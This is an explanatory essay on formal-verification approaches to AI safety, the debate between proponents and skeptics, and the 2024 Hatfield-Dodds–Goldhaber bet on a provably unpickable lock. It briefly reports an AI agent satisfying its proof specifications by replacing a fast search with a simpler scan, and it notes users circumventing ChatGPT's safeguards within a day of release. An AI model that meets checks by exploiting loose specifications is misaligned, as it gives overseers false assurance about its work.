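# Designing milestones and wagers that test claims about formal AI safety guarantees

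## Formal safety guarantees and the dispute over whether they can be had

Formal verification is a branch of computer science that uses machine-checkable mathematical proofs to show that a system satisfies a written specification. Chip designers and the writers of some critical software have relied on it for more than twenty years. Some AI researchers now want AI safety to rely heavily on it too. Before a powerful AI system, or a plan or program it has produced, may act on the world, they want a proof that it will stay within stated limits. Two papers set out this view most fully. *Provably safe systems* (2023) is by Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, a researcher at Beneficial AI Research. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) is by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, and its seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. Skeptics, some of whom work with formal methods, answer that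 the proofs will not extend to the physical world, or will not arrive in time to matter. Some of the disputants have since turned to dated predictions, most notably a 2024 bet of $1,000 against $10,000 on a provably unpickable lock.

### A sorting routine and its specification

Suppose a programmer writes a routine that puts a list of numbers in order. Testing it means running it on some lists and looking at what comes out. To verify it, she first has to write down what "sorts correctly" means. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) gives the usual form. A routine *f* is correct if

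for every list *l*, *f*(*l*) is a permutation of *l*, and *f*(*l*) is in increasing order.

The output must be in order and must be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same elements, each the same number of times. Both requirements are necessary. A routine that always returns an empty list meets the ordering requirement, since an empty list is trivially in order, and a routine that returns its input unchanged meets the permutation requirement. Together, the two requirements form the specification, which is the precise statement of what a system must or must not do.

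The programmer, or now an AI system, then writes a proof in a language such as Rocq or Lean, whose software checks every inference. The proof typically uses induction, showing that the routine is right for the empty list, and that if it is right for lists of a given length, it is also right for lists one element longer. The conclusion covers every list of every length, which no amount of testing could do. The proof checker, the processor and any assumptions the proof states still have to be taken on trust, and together they make up the trusted base. The checker can be very small, and Tegmark and Omohundro point to one of 300 lines. Hardware is a bigger worry. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

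Even a flawless proof establishes only what the specification states. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) includes a routine meant to sort the values at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. The machine-checked theorem about it establishes only that the call succeeds and that the output is as long as the input. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not cover order, and a routine that did nothing would satisfy it too. In *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build verified software, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 satisfied all 49 specifications of a library of sorted containers, but it did so by replacing a fast search method with a plain scan through the list, which is much easier to prove things about. The specifications constrained inputs and outputs but not speed. When the agent could supply only the proofs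 and not the code, it proved 24 of the 49.

Two gaps separate a program from what people want of it. A proof closes the gap between program and specification, given the trusted base. It does not close the specification–world gap, which is the difference between what someone proved and what people need to be true in reality. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) identifies two sources of this second gap. The requirement may miss what people intended, as the theorem about length does, or the proof may rest on a model of the surroundings that omits something important. Formalising the surroundings exposes hidden assumptions, but the formal description is itself a model and may also omit something important. The paper allows that certification remains possible where people have explicitly bounded both the intent and the relevant part of the world. A sorting routine, unlike a drone, comes close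 to meeting this condition because its world is a list in memory.

### World model, safety specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three parts. The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The sorting example did not include a world model. A sorting specification relates inputs to outputs, but safety usually concerns outcomes, so it also requires an account of how outputs lead to outcomes.

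One of the paper's examples is a machine that synthesises DNA. Its specification requires it to refuse sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins and to accept useful ones. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. For each sequence, an AI agent must verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. An output may pass if the verifier and the world model together establish that it is acceptable, so no one needs to understand the internals of the AI system that produced it.

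The paper uses "guaranteed" for a range of strengths and ranks each part by how much safety it would give if it worked. World models start at level 0, where the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a causal model, and at level 4, the model has been verified as a sound abstraction of fundamental physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. Verifiers run from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a classical proof is the special case where that bound is zero. Level 10 adds that people can read the proof. The authors want verifiers at level 8 or above for strong guarantees.

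A footnote in the paper quantifies how the guarantee depends on the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The proof does not determine ε. Someone has to estimate it from evidence about the world, and much of the dispute is about whether anyone can.

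### The case for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro start from an adversary far cleverer than its human opponents. It can manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence, but it cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible, so they argue that proof is the only protection that does not weaken as the adversary improves. They also cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Because computers have finitely many states, they argue, if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough system may find it. The theorem is sound, but it does not fully support this argument. It guarantees that a proof exists for a property that holds in the formal description, but it does not limit the proof's length or establish that the description fits the machine.

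The practical part of their case is that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, while checking one takes time proportional to its length. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for a proof, and a small trusted program can check it. Splitting the problem also shrinks the search, since finding two proofs of length *n* means searching about 2^*n* + 2^*n* candidates, against 2^(2*n*) for a single proof of twice the length. People had managed to verify an operating-system kernel, seL4, only with enormous labour. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make such work routine, and cited an increase in the share of theorems in one standard library that provers could prove, from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022.

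They propose that neural networks discover algorithms and that AI tools rewrite these as ordinary code with a proof attached. Hardware would run only code that had a proof. They would not try to verify large neural networks themselves, which they consider too messy. People would still write the specifications, with AI assistance.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue for formal guarantees because testing, the alternative, is weak. Testers can look hard and still miss problems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of release. To the objection that the world is too complex to model, they reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it is not evidence that they will be accurate enough.

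The *Vero* result suggests that the forecast about proof search has held up well, but writing correct specifications remains a problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that when AI systems translate ordinary language into formal specifications, the results are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning, so verification based on them can give false assurance. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives examples of how small the errors can be. For a problem whose input is a sorted array, one specification required strictly increasing values and so rejected the valid input 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, while another accepted the unsorted input 3, 2, 3.

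### The case against

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with roughly a million users, and is not opposed to formal methods. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) criticizes three hopes for them. The first is proving things about a model's weights. He argues that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond the tools, and that proofs treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers are irrelevant to the system that actually runs. The second is the world model, which he thinks only moves the problem, since the developer must now convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. The third is DNA machines that prove their products safe for humans, which he estimates would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

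Finally, he criticizes the plan to use AI to write verified software instead of deploying general AI. He likes verified software but doubts that explicit code will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so he expects developers to keep deploying unverified systems. He adds that a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and feeding the answer to a robot.

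Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) concentrates on the physical world. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, quotes it at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Dickson's central example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but none that it would land safely, or even that its computer had no defective transistors. He also argues that AI will help mainly with proving, while the hard parts are modelling and specification. If those have to wait for superintelligence, he argues, the help will come too late. He adds that someone who receives a proof about a machine still has to establish that it describes the actual machine.

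Ammann largely agrees about weights, and replies that guaranteed safe AI never depended on verifying them. She also accepts that guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect, but denies that the model has to be precise. It needs to be a *sound overapproximation*, which may be vague but must not be false. For example, a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can support a proof about overheating without predicting the temperature. Similarly, predicting the course of an infection would take an impossible simulation of the body, but one could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by checking that no pairing of its proteins with those on the surface of human cells would let it in. Ammann admits that this test is beyond present capabilities, and it would also ban some useful gene therapies. If a model turns out to be wrong in use, a monitor should detect the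 deviation and hand control to a more cautious backup.

Ammann also says the approach does not promise certainty. Martinez Suñe had made the same point to Dickson, who thought the proponents were promising a failure rate of zero, by explaining that the specification can itself contain probabilities of harm. Ammann thinks the approach suits power grids, supply chains and other domains that science understands well, but not chatbots.

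Sound overapproximation is the strongest idea in the reply, because it removes the demand for a perfect simulation. It still requires a reason to believe that the vague model is true, which the verifier cannot provide. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues against Dalrymple and colleagues that if the whole class of models under consideration is wrong, a policy may pass verification and still be catastrophic. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting under Ammann's reply, called the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". He also complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing for feasibility, but about the dangers of near-future AI when arguing for importance.

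### From argument to milestones

The two sides now agree on most general points. Both accept that proofs are about models, that large networks are hard to verify and that verified software would be good. They disagree about how good a model someone can build, for which systems, at what cost and by when. These questions are about future engineering, so another essay is unlikely to settle them.

The claims also change during the debate. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of AI that would synthesise only designs "provably safe for humans", which is the claim Hatfield-Dodds ridiculed. Dalrymple and colleagues made the more modest claim that synthesisers could be built that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In a comment under Ammann's reply, Omohundro explained that he had in mind a machine that provably makes only the sequences on a list drawn up by something like a biosafety board. This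 last version depends heavily on tamper-proof hardware and requires almost no microbiology. Refuting or defending one version does not settle the others.

The conduct of research programmes does not settle much either. Dalrymple's programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, set out to provide assurance for AI that controls physical systems. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), he described a move to a wider toolkit for mathematical assurance, including software and hardware verification. ARIA now emphasises cybersecurity on its *Safeguarded AI* page, citing the rapid advance of frontier AI. These announcements are consistent both with a retreat from the physical world, as a skeptic may see it, and with a sensible decision to start where the tools already work, as a proponent may.

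Hatfield-Dodds ended his comment by calling the agenda "vaporware" and asking for a demonstration project, which might make him lose his bet. Another commenter thought "vaporware" was unfair because the main paper was less than a year old and he knew of no researcher who had promised significant projects for 2024. That answer was reasonable at the time, but it will not be reasonable indefinitely, and nobody in the exchange said when a demonstration project should be expected.

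A *milestone* is a described achievement that either happens by a stated date or does not. It becomes a *wager* when two parties stake money or reputation on it at stated odds. The *resolution condition* is the text a judge uses to decide whether the achievement took place, and the sorting example shows that its wording can decide the outcome. If the text requires only "a verified sorting routine", a judge has no clear ground for rejecting the theorem about length.

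A milestone is *discriminating* if the two sides give it clearly different probabilities, so that the result should change an observer's view. A machine-checked proof of a sorting routine by next year is not discriminating, because everyone expects it. Nor is a proof that a chatbot will never harm anyone, because hardly anyone expects that, and Ammann doesn't either. A proponent might give a useful milestone a 70% chance and a skeptic 10%. Such a milestone will usually have to cover part of the specification–world gap, since few of the skeptics doubt that AI can prove theorems about code.

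## The 2024 bet on an unpickable lock

Hatfield-Dodds's bet, which he said a demonstration project might make him lose, is about a mechanical lock. It began in August 2024, when *Provably Safe AI*, a post by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro, listed fourteen projects on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about AI safety. Both were co-authors of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. Goldhaber was then director of FAR.Labs, according to *Ben Goldhaber*, his profile on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

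Most of the fourteen projects are large and loosely described, but the eighth has the small, concrete goal of designing a "provably unpickable mechanical lock". The project would involve simulating lock designs and ways of picking them, verifying human-designed locks, and having AI systems generate new designs with proofs that they cannot be picked mechanically.

In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, the world model would describe the lock's parts and how they move when someone pushes, turns or strikes them. The safety specification would require that nobody can open the lock by picking it, and the verifier would check a proof that the lock, as described, meets that specification. Simulation alone would not be enough, because a picker may do something that nobody simulated.

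### The offer

Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments under the list. He thought most of the proposals were too vague to have an opinion on, but he called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that an attempt would fail in design, in manufacture, or because someone picked the lock. He would stake up to $10,000 at odds of up to 10:1, so an opponent could risk $1,000 to win $10,000. He wanted to place the bet by the end of 2024 and resolve it by the end of 2026, because he was wary of the practical difficulties of very long bets. He made similar offers on some of the other projects.

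In the same comment he said that he had declined an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He supported the research as part of a varied portfolio, but expected serious and in practice fatal problems in defining both the world model and the specification. As an exercise, he asked what each would look like for a biology lab, where the specification has to block unsafe outcomes without blocking legitimate research. A lock looks much easier because its specification seems to fit in one sentence.

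In *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, Hatfield-Dodds had earlier offered a $1,000 prize for a proof he considered far easier than proving an advanced AI safe. The winner had to take a neural network that reads handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy and prove the largest possible change in the probability it assigns to a digit when its input changes. Vanessa Kosoy, who favours a mathematical theory of AI safety, replied that he was attacking a strawman, because nobody intended to prove theorems about specific datasets. Hatfield-Dodds apologised for being unclear. The prize revealed little about the proponents' plans, because he had chosen a theorem they did not want. Goldhaber and Omohundro could hardly make the same objection to the 2024 bet, because they had proposed the lock themselves.

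Goldhaber agreed that the lock was a compact crux for many parts of the agenda and said he would like to take the bet. Hatfield-Dodds drafted terms, and the two negotiated in public before settling on stakes of $1,000 from Goldhaber and $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds.

### The terms

Under the bet, the lock must exist by the end of 2026, and expert lockpickers then have until the end of 2027 to defeat it.

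| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, or the proof does not establish that mechanical picking cannot open it, or fewer than three consistent copies exist | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| The lock exists in time and someone picks it by the end of 2027 | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| The lock exists in time and credible expert attempts to pick it have failed by the end of 2027 | Goldhaber wins |
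| It is unclear whether anyone really produced the locks, or nobody makes a credible attempt to pick one | Neutral: each gives half his stake to a charity they agree on |

The design must also have at least a thousand different keys that are secure against picking, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study the design in advance.

In his 2024 talk, Hatfield-Dodds described a chain from the properties people want, through the specification and the implementation, to reality. He considered the gap at each step a substantial difficulty. The bet tests all of these gaps, so a proof alone cannot win it.

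The proof must cover picking, which rules out a verified design whose theorem is about something easier. A designer could otherwise prove, for example, that the right key always opens the lock. That would be a true theorem about the lock, like the previous section's theorem about a sorting routine's output length, but it would not show that the lock is secure. The terms do not name a proof language or a checker, so the designers choose the trusted base. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* sets out a separate $256 wager, made by other people, about bugs in one possible part of that base, the Lean proof checker.

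Goldhaber questioned the requirement for three copies, saying he would still consider it an important experiment if someone used these methods to make a single prototype but could not work out how to manufacture it at scale. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock you can make only once is not practically usable, and that spare copies would make it easier to hold picking attempts and would help if one were damaged. The copies have to be consistent with one another, so three objects that include prototypes or other designs would not count. Goldhaber accepted this. Another good reason for the clause, which neither of them gave, is that a proof about a design applies only to objects that match the design closely enough, and a single copy might succeed by luck.

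The thousand-key condition guards against a lock that is secure only for a few special keys. Hatfield-Dodds did not require anyone to cut all thousand, as long as they clearly could. He also allowed the lock to accept many more keys than the proof covered, as long as there were enough secure ones to be useful.

Publishing the design helps rule out a lock that resists picking only because nobody knows how it works. Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that the principles and detailed schematics of existing mechanical locks are widely known. If the new lock's design stayed secret, failed attempts to pick it would show that secret designs are harder to exploit, not that this one was better.

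Attempts to pick the lock guard against a proof that is valid but rests on a wrong model of the lock. The attempts have to be credible and come from experts, because a lock has barely been tested if nobody skilled has tried to open it. Hatfield-Dodds suggested an open challenge at DEF CON, a hacker convention. Another commenter liked the idea and suspected that the organisers would agree to offer a Black Badge, the convention's highest award.

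The neutral outcome covers cases where declaring a winner would be unfair to either side. Hatfield-Dodds gave the example of someone bending a part a few hours into a contest so that the key no longer works. He suggested treating this result as neutral because the lock has neither been picked nor survived a full attempt.

The bet is neutral if there were "no credible attempts to pick a verified lock". Read literally, this clause also applies if nobody ever builds a verified lock, since there is then nothing to pick. The bettors evidently did not mean this. The first deadline comes a year earlier and gives Hatfield-Dodds the win if there is no lock, and his original offer expressly covered the case where nobody tried. Still, a judge has to rely on the parties' intent to correct this small flaw in the wording.

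Hatfield-Dodds had said he was happy to discuss making the bet conditional on a registered attempt, but the final terms contain no such condition. Goldhaber therefore loses his $1,000 even if nobody starts work on a lock.

To judge any disputes, they agreed on Raemon, a member of the Lightcone team, which runs LessWrong. If he is unavailable, the judge will be a majority of that team or someone it nominates, subject to approval by habryka, another member. Raemon accepted, but warned that he didn't know much about the field. He said he would probably defer to a majority vote of the team, but would make sure the vote happened and check that the result was sane.

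Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber settled the stakes last, after a misunderstanding. Hatfield-Dodds asked Goldhaber to confirm the "size" of the bet, meaning the amount of money, and Goldhaber replied that he was happy with three locks.

### What counts as picking

The terms do not define picking a lock. A commenter raised this while the bettors were still negotiating, and suggested settling unusual cases in advance. The commenter thought that a special device should probably count if it opens the lock without damaging it, by a mechanical operation that would surprise anyone who knows only the traditional methods. A robot arm that takes the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket and puts it in the lock should not count, in the commenter's view.

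Another commenter disagreed, arguing that any specification will have holes its writer did not anticipate. Writing a solid definition of picking is therefore a large part of what makes verifying the lock difficult, and the commenter saw no sense in doing that work before placing the bet. They preferred to let a trusted arbiter decide later whether the definition used in the proof was adequate. The commenter who had raised the problem replied that a loose discussion would be enough to check that the bettors had roughly the same thing in mind, but did not offer a definition.

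The bettors had run into the specification problem while writing a bet about it. They agreed about almost everything else in the bet, but they were relying on a word that neither had defined, even though the bet concerned an object much simpler than a biology lab.

The omission could decide the result. Suppose the proof covers every tool that enters through the keyhole, and an expert opens the lock by tapping on its case. The theorem would still be true, but Hatfield-Dodds would say that the attempt had succeeded, while Goldhaber could say that tapping on the case is not picking. Hatfield-Dodds would have the better argument if the bet is meant to inform the wider dispute, since the lock would have failed through exactly the kind of gap that skeptics warn about. But a definition of picking that included drilling would make the bet impossible for Goldhaber to win, because no lock resists a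 large enough drill.

A detailed definition in August 2024 might have let designers meet its wording with a lock that nobody would call secure. Leaving the definition until later avoided that risk, but it also left a technical judgement to an arbiter who had said that he did not know the field well. A short list of examples, stating for instance that special tools were allowed and stolen keys were not, would have avoided the most likely disputes without a full definition.

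Omohundro discussed the same problem with a third commenter, who observed that any proof would depend on its definition of mechanical picking and on a sufficiently accurate model of the physics. The commenter asked whether a key-shaped object with pressure sensors and cuts whose depth could be adjusted electronically would count as a pick. Omohundro agreed that every formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. For the most critical infrastructure, he would want a proof against any agent that obeys the laws of physics. Ordinary front doors are far less secure than that. An unskilled person can open many of them in moments with a *bump key*, a key with all its cuts filed down that the attacker inserts and taps with a mallet.

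### Omohundro's design

Omohundro wanted a lock that would also resist the electronic key, and he described a general approach to building one. The way people pick common pin-tumbler locks shows why it might work. A row of spring-loaded pins stops the cylinder from turning until the key lifts each pin to the right height. With five pins and six possible heights for each, there are 6^5 = 7,776 different keys, but a picker can set the pins one at a time. No lock is perfectly made, so when the picker turns the cylinder slightly, one pin usually jams before the others. The picker can feel when that pin reaches the right height and then moves on to the next, which takes at most 5 × 6 = 30 trials in all.

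The picker succeeds because he can get information about one pin at a time. According to Omohundro, this is possible because present locks sense the key's pattern and check it in the same place. He would physically isolate the sensing part from the checking part, so that an attacker could not get any information about the correct key from the part he can reach.

If the isolation were perfect, a failed attempt would reveal only that the key tried was wrong. With *K* equally likely keys, an attacker who tried *n* different ones would succeed with probability *n*/*K*. Picking the lock pin by pin would no longer work, and the sensors on the electronic key would have nothing useful to measure.

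The formula also shows that the one-sentence specification is inadequate. No lock can guarantee that nobody without the key will ever open it, because an attacker can try every key in turn. The bet requires only a thousand secure keys, so an electronic key could try them all in less than 17 minutes at one per second, even if failed attempts revealed nothing about the correct key. A serious specification would have to limit the number of attempts or give a probability of success, and a serious design would need many more keys or some way of slowing the attacker down. The terms of the bet do not specify whether trying every key counts as picking.

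The isolation itself would be hard to prove. Two parts that are separate in a drawing may still transmit vibrations to each other, or wear in a way that reveals which key people normally use. Omohundro wrote about a similar problem with steel beams. Mechanical engineers have good models of how beams bend, but an adversary who can interfere with their manufacture may be able to make those models false. He concluded that formal models also need to include possible weaknesses in their own assumptions. This is sound advice, but it does not give the designer a way to know when the list of weaknesses is complete.

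The September 2024 issue of the newsletter Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI quotes a commenter, Tdietterich, who proposed calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far researchers shrink the assumptions. The bet gives Goldhaber no credit for a lock that is later picked, but by Tdietterich's measure such a lock would still be progress if its proof listed its assumptions, because the successful attack would show which assumption was false.

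Manufacturing causes another difficulty because no two copies of a part have exactly the same dimensions. Goldhaber and Omohundro's post drew a similar objection about computer hardware not always behaving identically, and Omohundro answered with a form of the sound overapproximation that Ammann later defended. A proof can use *enclosures*, which are ranges guaranteed to contain the true value. A lock designer could likewise state a range for a pin's length and prove the lock secure for every length in that range.

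The difficulty is keeping the ranges narrow enough to be useful. Omohundro gave the example of calculating *x* − *x* when *x* is somewhere between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but the simplest form of interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they could differ, so it returns a range from −1 (0 − 1) to 1 (1 − 0). The security of a lock depends on small differences between the sizes of its parts, so loose bounds could easily allow for a gap that no real lock would have.

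One can do better by tracking how quantities depend on one another, or by splitting the ranges into smaller pieces and treating each separately. A critic in the thread objected that tracking every dependence takes exponential time, but he was talking about large neural networks, and the objection is much less serious for a lock with a few dozen parts. Knowing whether the model includes everything a picker might do is harder than the mathematics of tolerances, which probably wouldn't defeat the project.

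### Why Omohundro did not bet

Omohundro had a design in mind but declined to bet on it, writing that he was "not into betting". He was claiming only that the projects should happen, not that they would. He thought they were important and would not be easy, but he saw no huge barriers to them.

It is fair to distinguish what should happen from what will happen, since someone can recommend a lock and still expect that nobody will pay for it. But the claim that there are no huge barriers is about feasibility, and a bet could test it. Hatfield-Dodds had offered to discuss a bet that would count only if someone registered an attempt, so Omohundro would not have had to predict whether anyone would take up his recommendation.

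Omohundro recommended the projects because of his view of adversaries. In other comments on LessWrong in 2024, he accepted that testing can give real bounds on the probability of failure if people use a system much as the testers did. But an attacker looks for the strange cases that nobody tested. He expected AI to make such attackers common, and argued that nobody should expose the public to a system without provable bounds on its safety. He thought proofs could bound the probability of physical failures, though he did not claim they could prevent them altogether, and that good design could limit the damage and make failures harder for an adversary to cause.

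This is an argument for wanting a provably unpickable lock, but it doesn't show whether anyone can build one by a given date, which is what Hatfield-Dodds had asked. Of the two people who wrote the list, only Goldhaber bet money on the answer.

### Where the bet stands

Goldhaber later told Hatfield-Dodds that his probability of winning had fallen below 10%. At the odds he had accepted, he needed a probability of about 9% to break even. His note refers to "the past six months", which suggests he wrote it in early 2025. He had expected at least one relevant project connecting the physical and digital worlds to start in that time. None had, so he doubted a lock would be ready by the deadline. He did not concede, because he was unsure how far AI help alone could get.

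His update is evidence about how much effort went into the lock, but only weak evidence about whether the lock is possible, since nobody had tried to design one and failed. Omohundro was disappointed too. In 2024 he wrote that he would have expected "huge interest and forward movement" on provable safety in general, and was sad not to see much of it.

The proponents' own strategy may be part of the explanation. Goldhaber and Omohundro had advised people to prepare for powerful future AI tools and not to put large efforts into building systems with the tools of 2024. They thought that in two years an AI system might take an afternoon to produce a verified implementation of something that would take a software team a year. In September 2024, the week OpenAI released its o1 model, Omohundro wrote that he had been waiting for language models to get good at proving theorems and producing verified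 software, and that o1 might mark that point. Waiting makes sense if better tools are about to arrive, but the bet allowed a little over two years from the first offer to the first deadline, so waiting would use up most of the time available to build the lock.

AI systems have become much better at proofs, as the *Vero* results in the previous section show, but this helps with only part of what the bet requires. To win, someone also has to build a formal model of a lock and of the ways to attack it, and then make at least three copies of the lock that match the model.

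By July 2026 neither bettor had announced a settlement in the thread, and nobody there had presented a verified design. As of October 2026, the first deadline, 31 December 2026, has not passed. If no verified lock with three consistent copies exists by then, Hatfield-Dodds wins $1,000. If one does, the pickers have until 31 December 2027 to open it.

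## Finding the claims on which the two sides differ

The lock bet tests whether someone can prove a useful fact about a physical object and then build the object. People who call formal guarantees achievable usually mean more than that, and many skeptics accept part of what they mean. The debate runs together at least five claims:

1. AI systems will write machine-checked proofs at scale.
2. Developers will verify important software.
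3. Engineers will get guarantees about physical systems by way of world models.
4. Researchers will verify neural networks themselves.
5. Operators will deploy AI only behind such checks.

Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another. An AI system can prove hard theorems without having a correct model of a lock, and a verified operating system can exist without anyone being obliged to run it. The two sides hardly disagree about several of the five claims, so a milestone based on those claims cannot distinguish between their positions.

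### AI will write the proofs

In their 9 August 2024 post proposing the lock, Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems "at the level of human PhD's" in about two years. Omohundro wrote elsewhere that month that this would make many safety applications possible. The skeptics in the thread did not contest the forecast. One commenter wrote "I buy the automation argument" but thought the full plan would take a Manhattan Project of at least five to ten years, even with powerful AI, because people's habits and physical infrastructure would slow it down.

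The forecast fell due in August 2026. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that solve or make substantial progress on open problems. Each problem had been open for at least ten years, according to Quartz (2026). All ten results came with complete Lean proofs, with no use of "sorry", the keyword that stands in for an unproved step. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

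OpenAI gave more of this information with its next release, on 6 October, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model along with figures on how many problems the model had attempted. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports roughly 4,000 problems and 372 families of related results. That is about one family for every eleven problems, which suggests that the model failed far more often than it succeeded. The ratio isn't a proper success rate, though, because a family can contain several results and much depends on which problems OpenAI chose.

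The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half the results came out without full verification. A proof checker rejects an inference that depends on a wrong sign, so the withdrawals are a reason to formalise the rest. But a checker can't establish whether the theorem in the Lean file is the one mathematicians wanted, or whether it is new or important. Human experts have to judge that, and they had barely begun.

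Despite these reservations, the 2024 forecast should count as correct, and its timing was right almost to the month. Settling a ten-year-old problem would be a very good result for a doctoral student. A judge would still have had trouble with the wording, because "PhD level" could mean either the best result a system achieves or what it achieves reliably, and the October figures suggest that these differ greatly. Goldhaber and Omohundro had also reported only what many researchers believed, so their sentence could have been true even if AI had made no progress.

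None of this should change an observer's view of the wider dispute much, because few people on either side had predicted that AI would fail at writing proofs.

### Developers will verify important software

Goldhaber and Omohundro's post also describes a scenario for 2025 in which groups fine-tune Llama 4, which was then the next open model expected from Meta, to generate verified software and hardware. Organisations feed it their existing code and documentation and get back verified replacements. The world's "software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear", and chipmakers redesign their chips in the same way.

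This did not happen in 2025. In December of that year, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote in *Prediction* (2025) that formal verification was still mostly confined to research projects. He said that industrial engineers rarely used it, even for medical devices and aircraft, and that a specialist still had to guide an AI system through a proof. Goldhaber and Omohundro had called theirs a "potential positive scenario" and given it no probability, so scoring it as a failed prediction would be harsh. But it was a poor guide to timing. AI systems learned to prove things roughly on schedule, while the replacement of the world's software hardly started.

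Kleppmann expects that to change for economic reasons. Proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about half a person-day per line. For most software, bugs cost less than that. If AI makes proofs cheap, they will cost less than the bugs. AI-written code adds a second reason to verify, because somebody would otherwise have to review it. He predicts that verification will probably go mainstream "in the foreseeable future" and that culture will soon hold it back more than technology. He sets no date and no threshold for "mainstream", so nobody can grade the prediction.

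A promise by Tegmark has the same defect. In a talk published in November 2025, he said that his group was verifying Signal, which would be "the first ever formally verified messaging app". He gave no completion date and did not say what the proof would cover. It might cover only the encryption protocol, or also the code on the phone, or also what happens when a user changes phones. Changing phones matters for security, and Tegmark and Omohundro had listed password resets and moves to new devices among the things that need protecting. A judge who received a proof about the protocol alone could not tell from Tegmark's statement whether he had kept the promise.

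People disagree about how fast verified software will spread, but they don't divide into proponents and skeptics on this question. Omohundro suspected that the big shifts would come only after AI had caused disasters, so slow adoption would not refute him. Fast adoption would not refute Hatfield-Dodds either, because in his 2024 talk he called himself "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified software and objected only that it is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety".

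A milestone provides little evidence about which side is right if both sides give it similar odds. Suppose, for example, that proponents see an 80% chance that a widely used program will have a verified version by a certain date, and skeptics see a 70% chance. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one side is right divided by its probability if the other is right, is then 80/70, or about 1.14. If the milestone is met, an observer who began undecided would move from 50% to about 53% in favour of the proponents. If the proponents had instead said 50% and the skeptics 5%, the ratio would be 10, and the same observer would move to about 91%.

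The two sides begin to disagree when a proof has to cover a program's effects on other systems. One commenter in 2024, a keen supporter of programs that carry their own proofs, thought it feasible to prove that a program will do what its owner wants whatever input it receives. But proving that the program is no threat to anything else would require a description of every system it might touch, and the commenter knew of no technique that comes close. For example, the program might send a series of ordinary requests to somebody's database server and trigger an unknown bug. A specification that forbids all contact with other systems would avoid the difficulty, but it would also forbid most useful software. A software milestone therefore begins to distinguish between the two sides' claims when its specification covers effects outside the software.

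### Engineers will get guarantees about physical systems

Tegmark and Omohundro affirm the broadest form of the physical claim. They argue that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and that the challenge is to bound the approximation error. They want a framework that covers everything "from locks and motors to DNA synthesizers". According to the 2024 post, every engineering discipline should have a formal codification grounded in fundamental physics.

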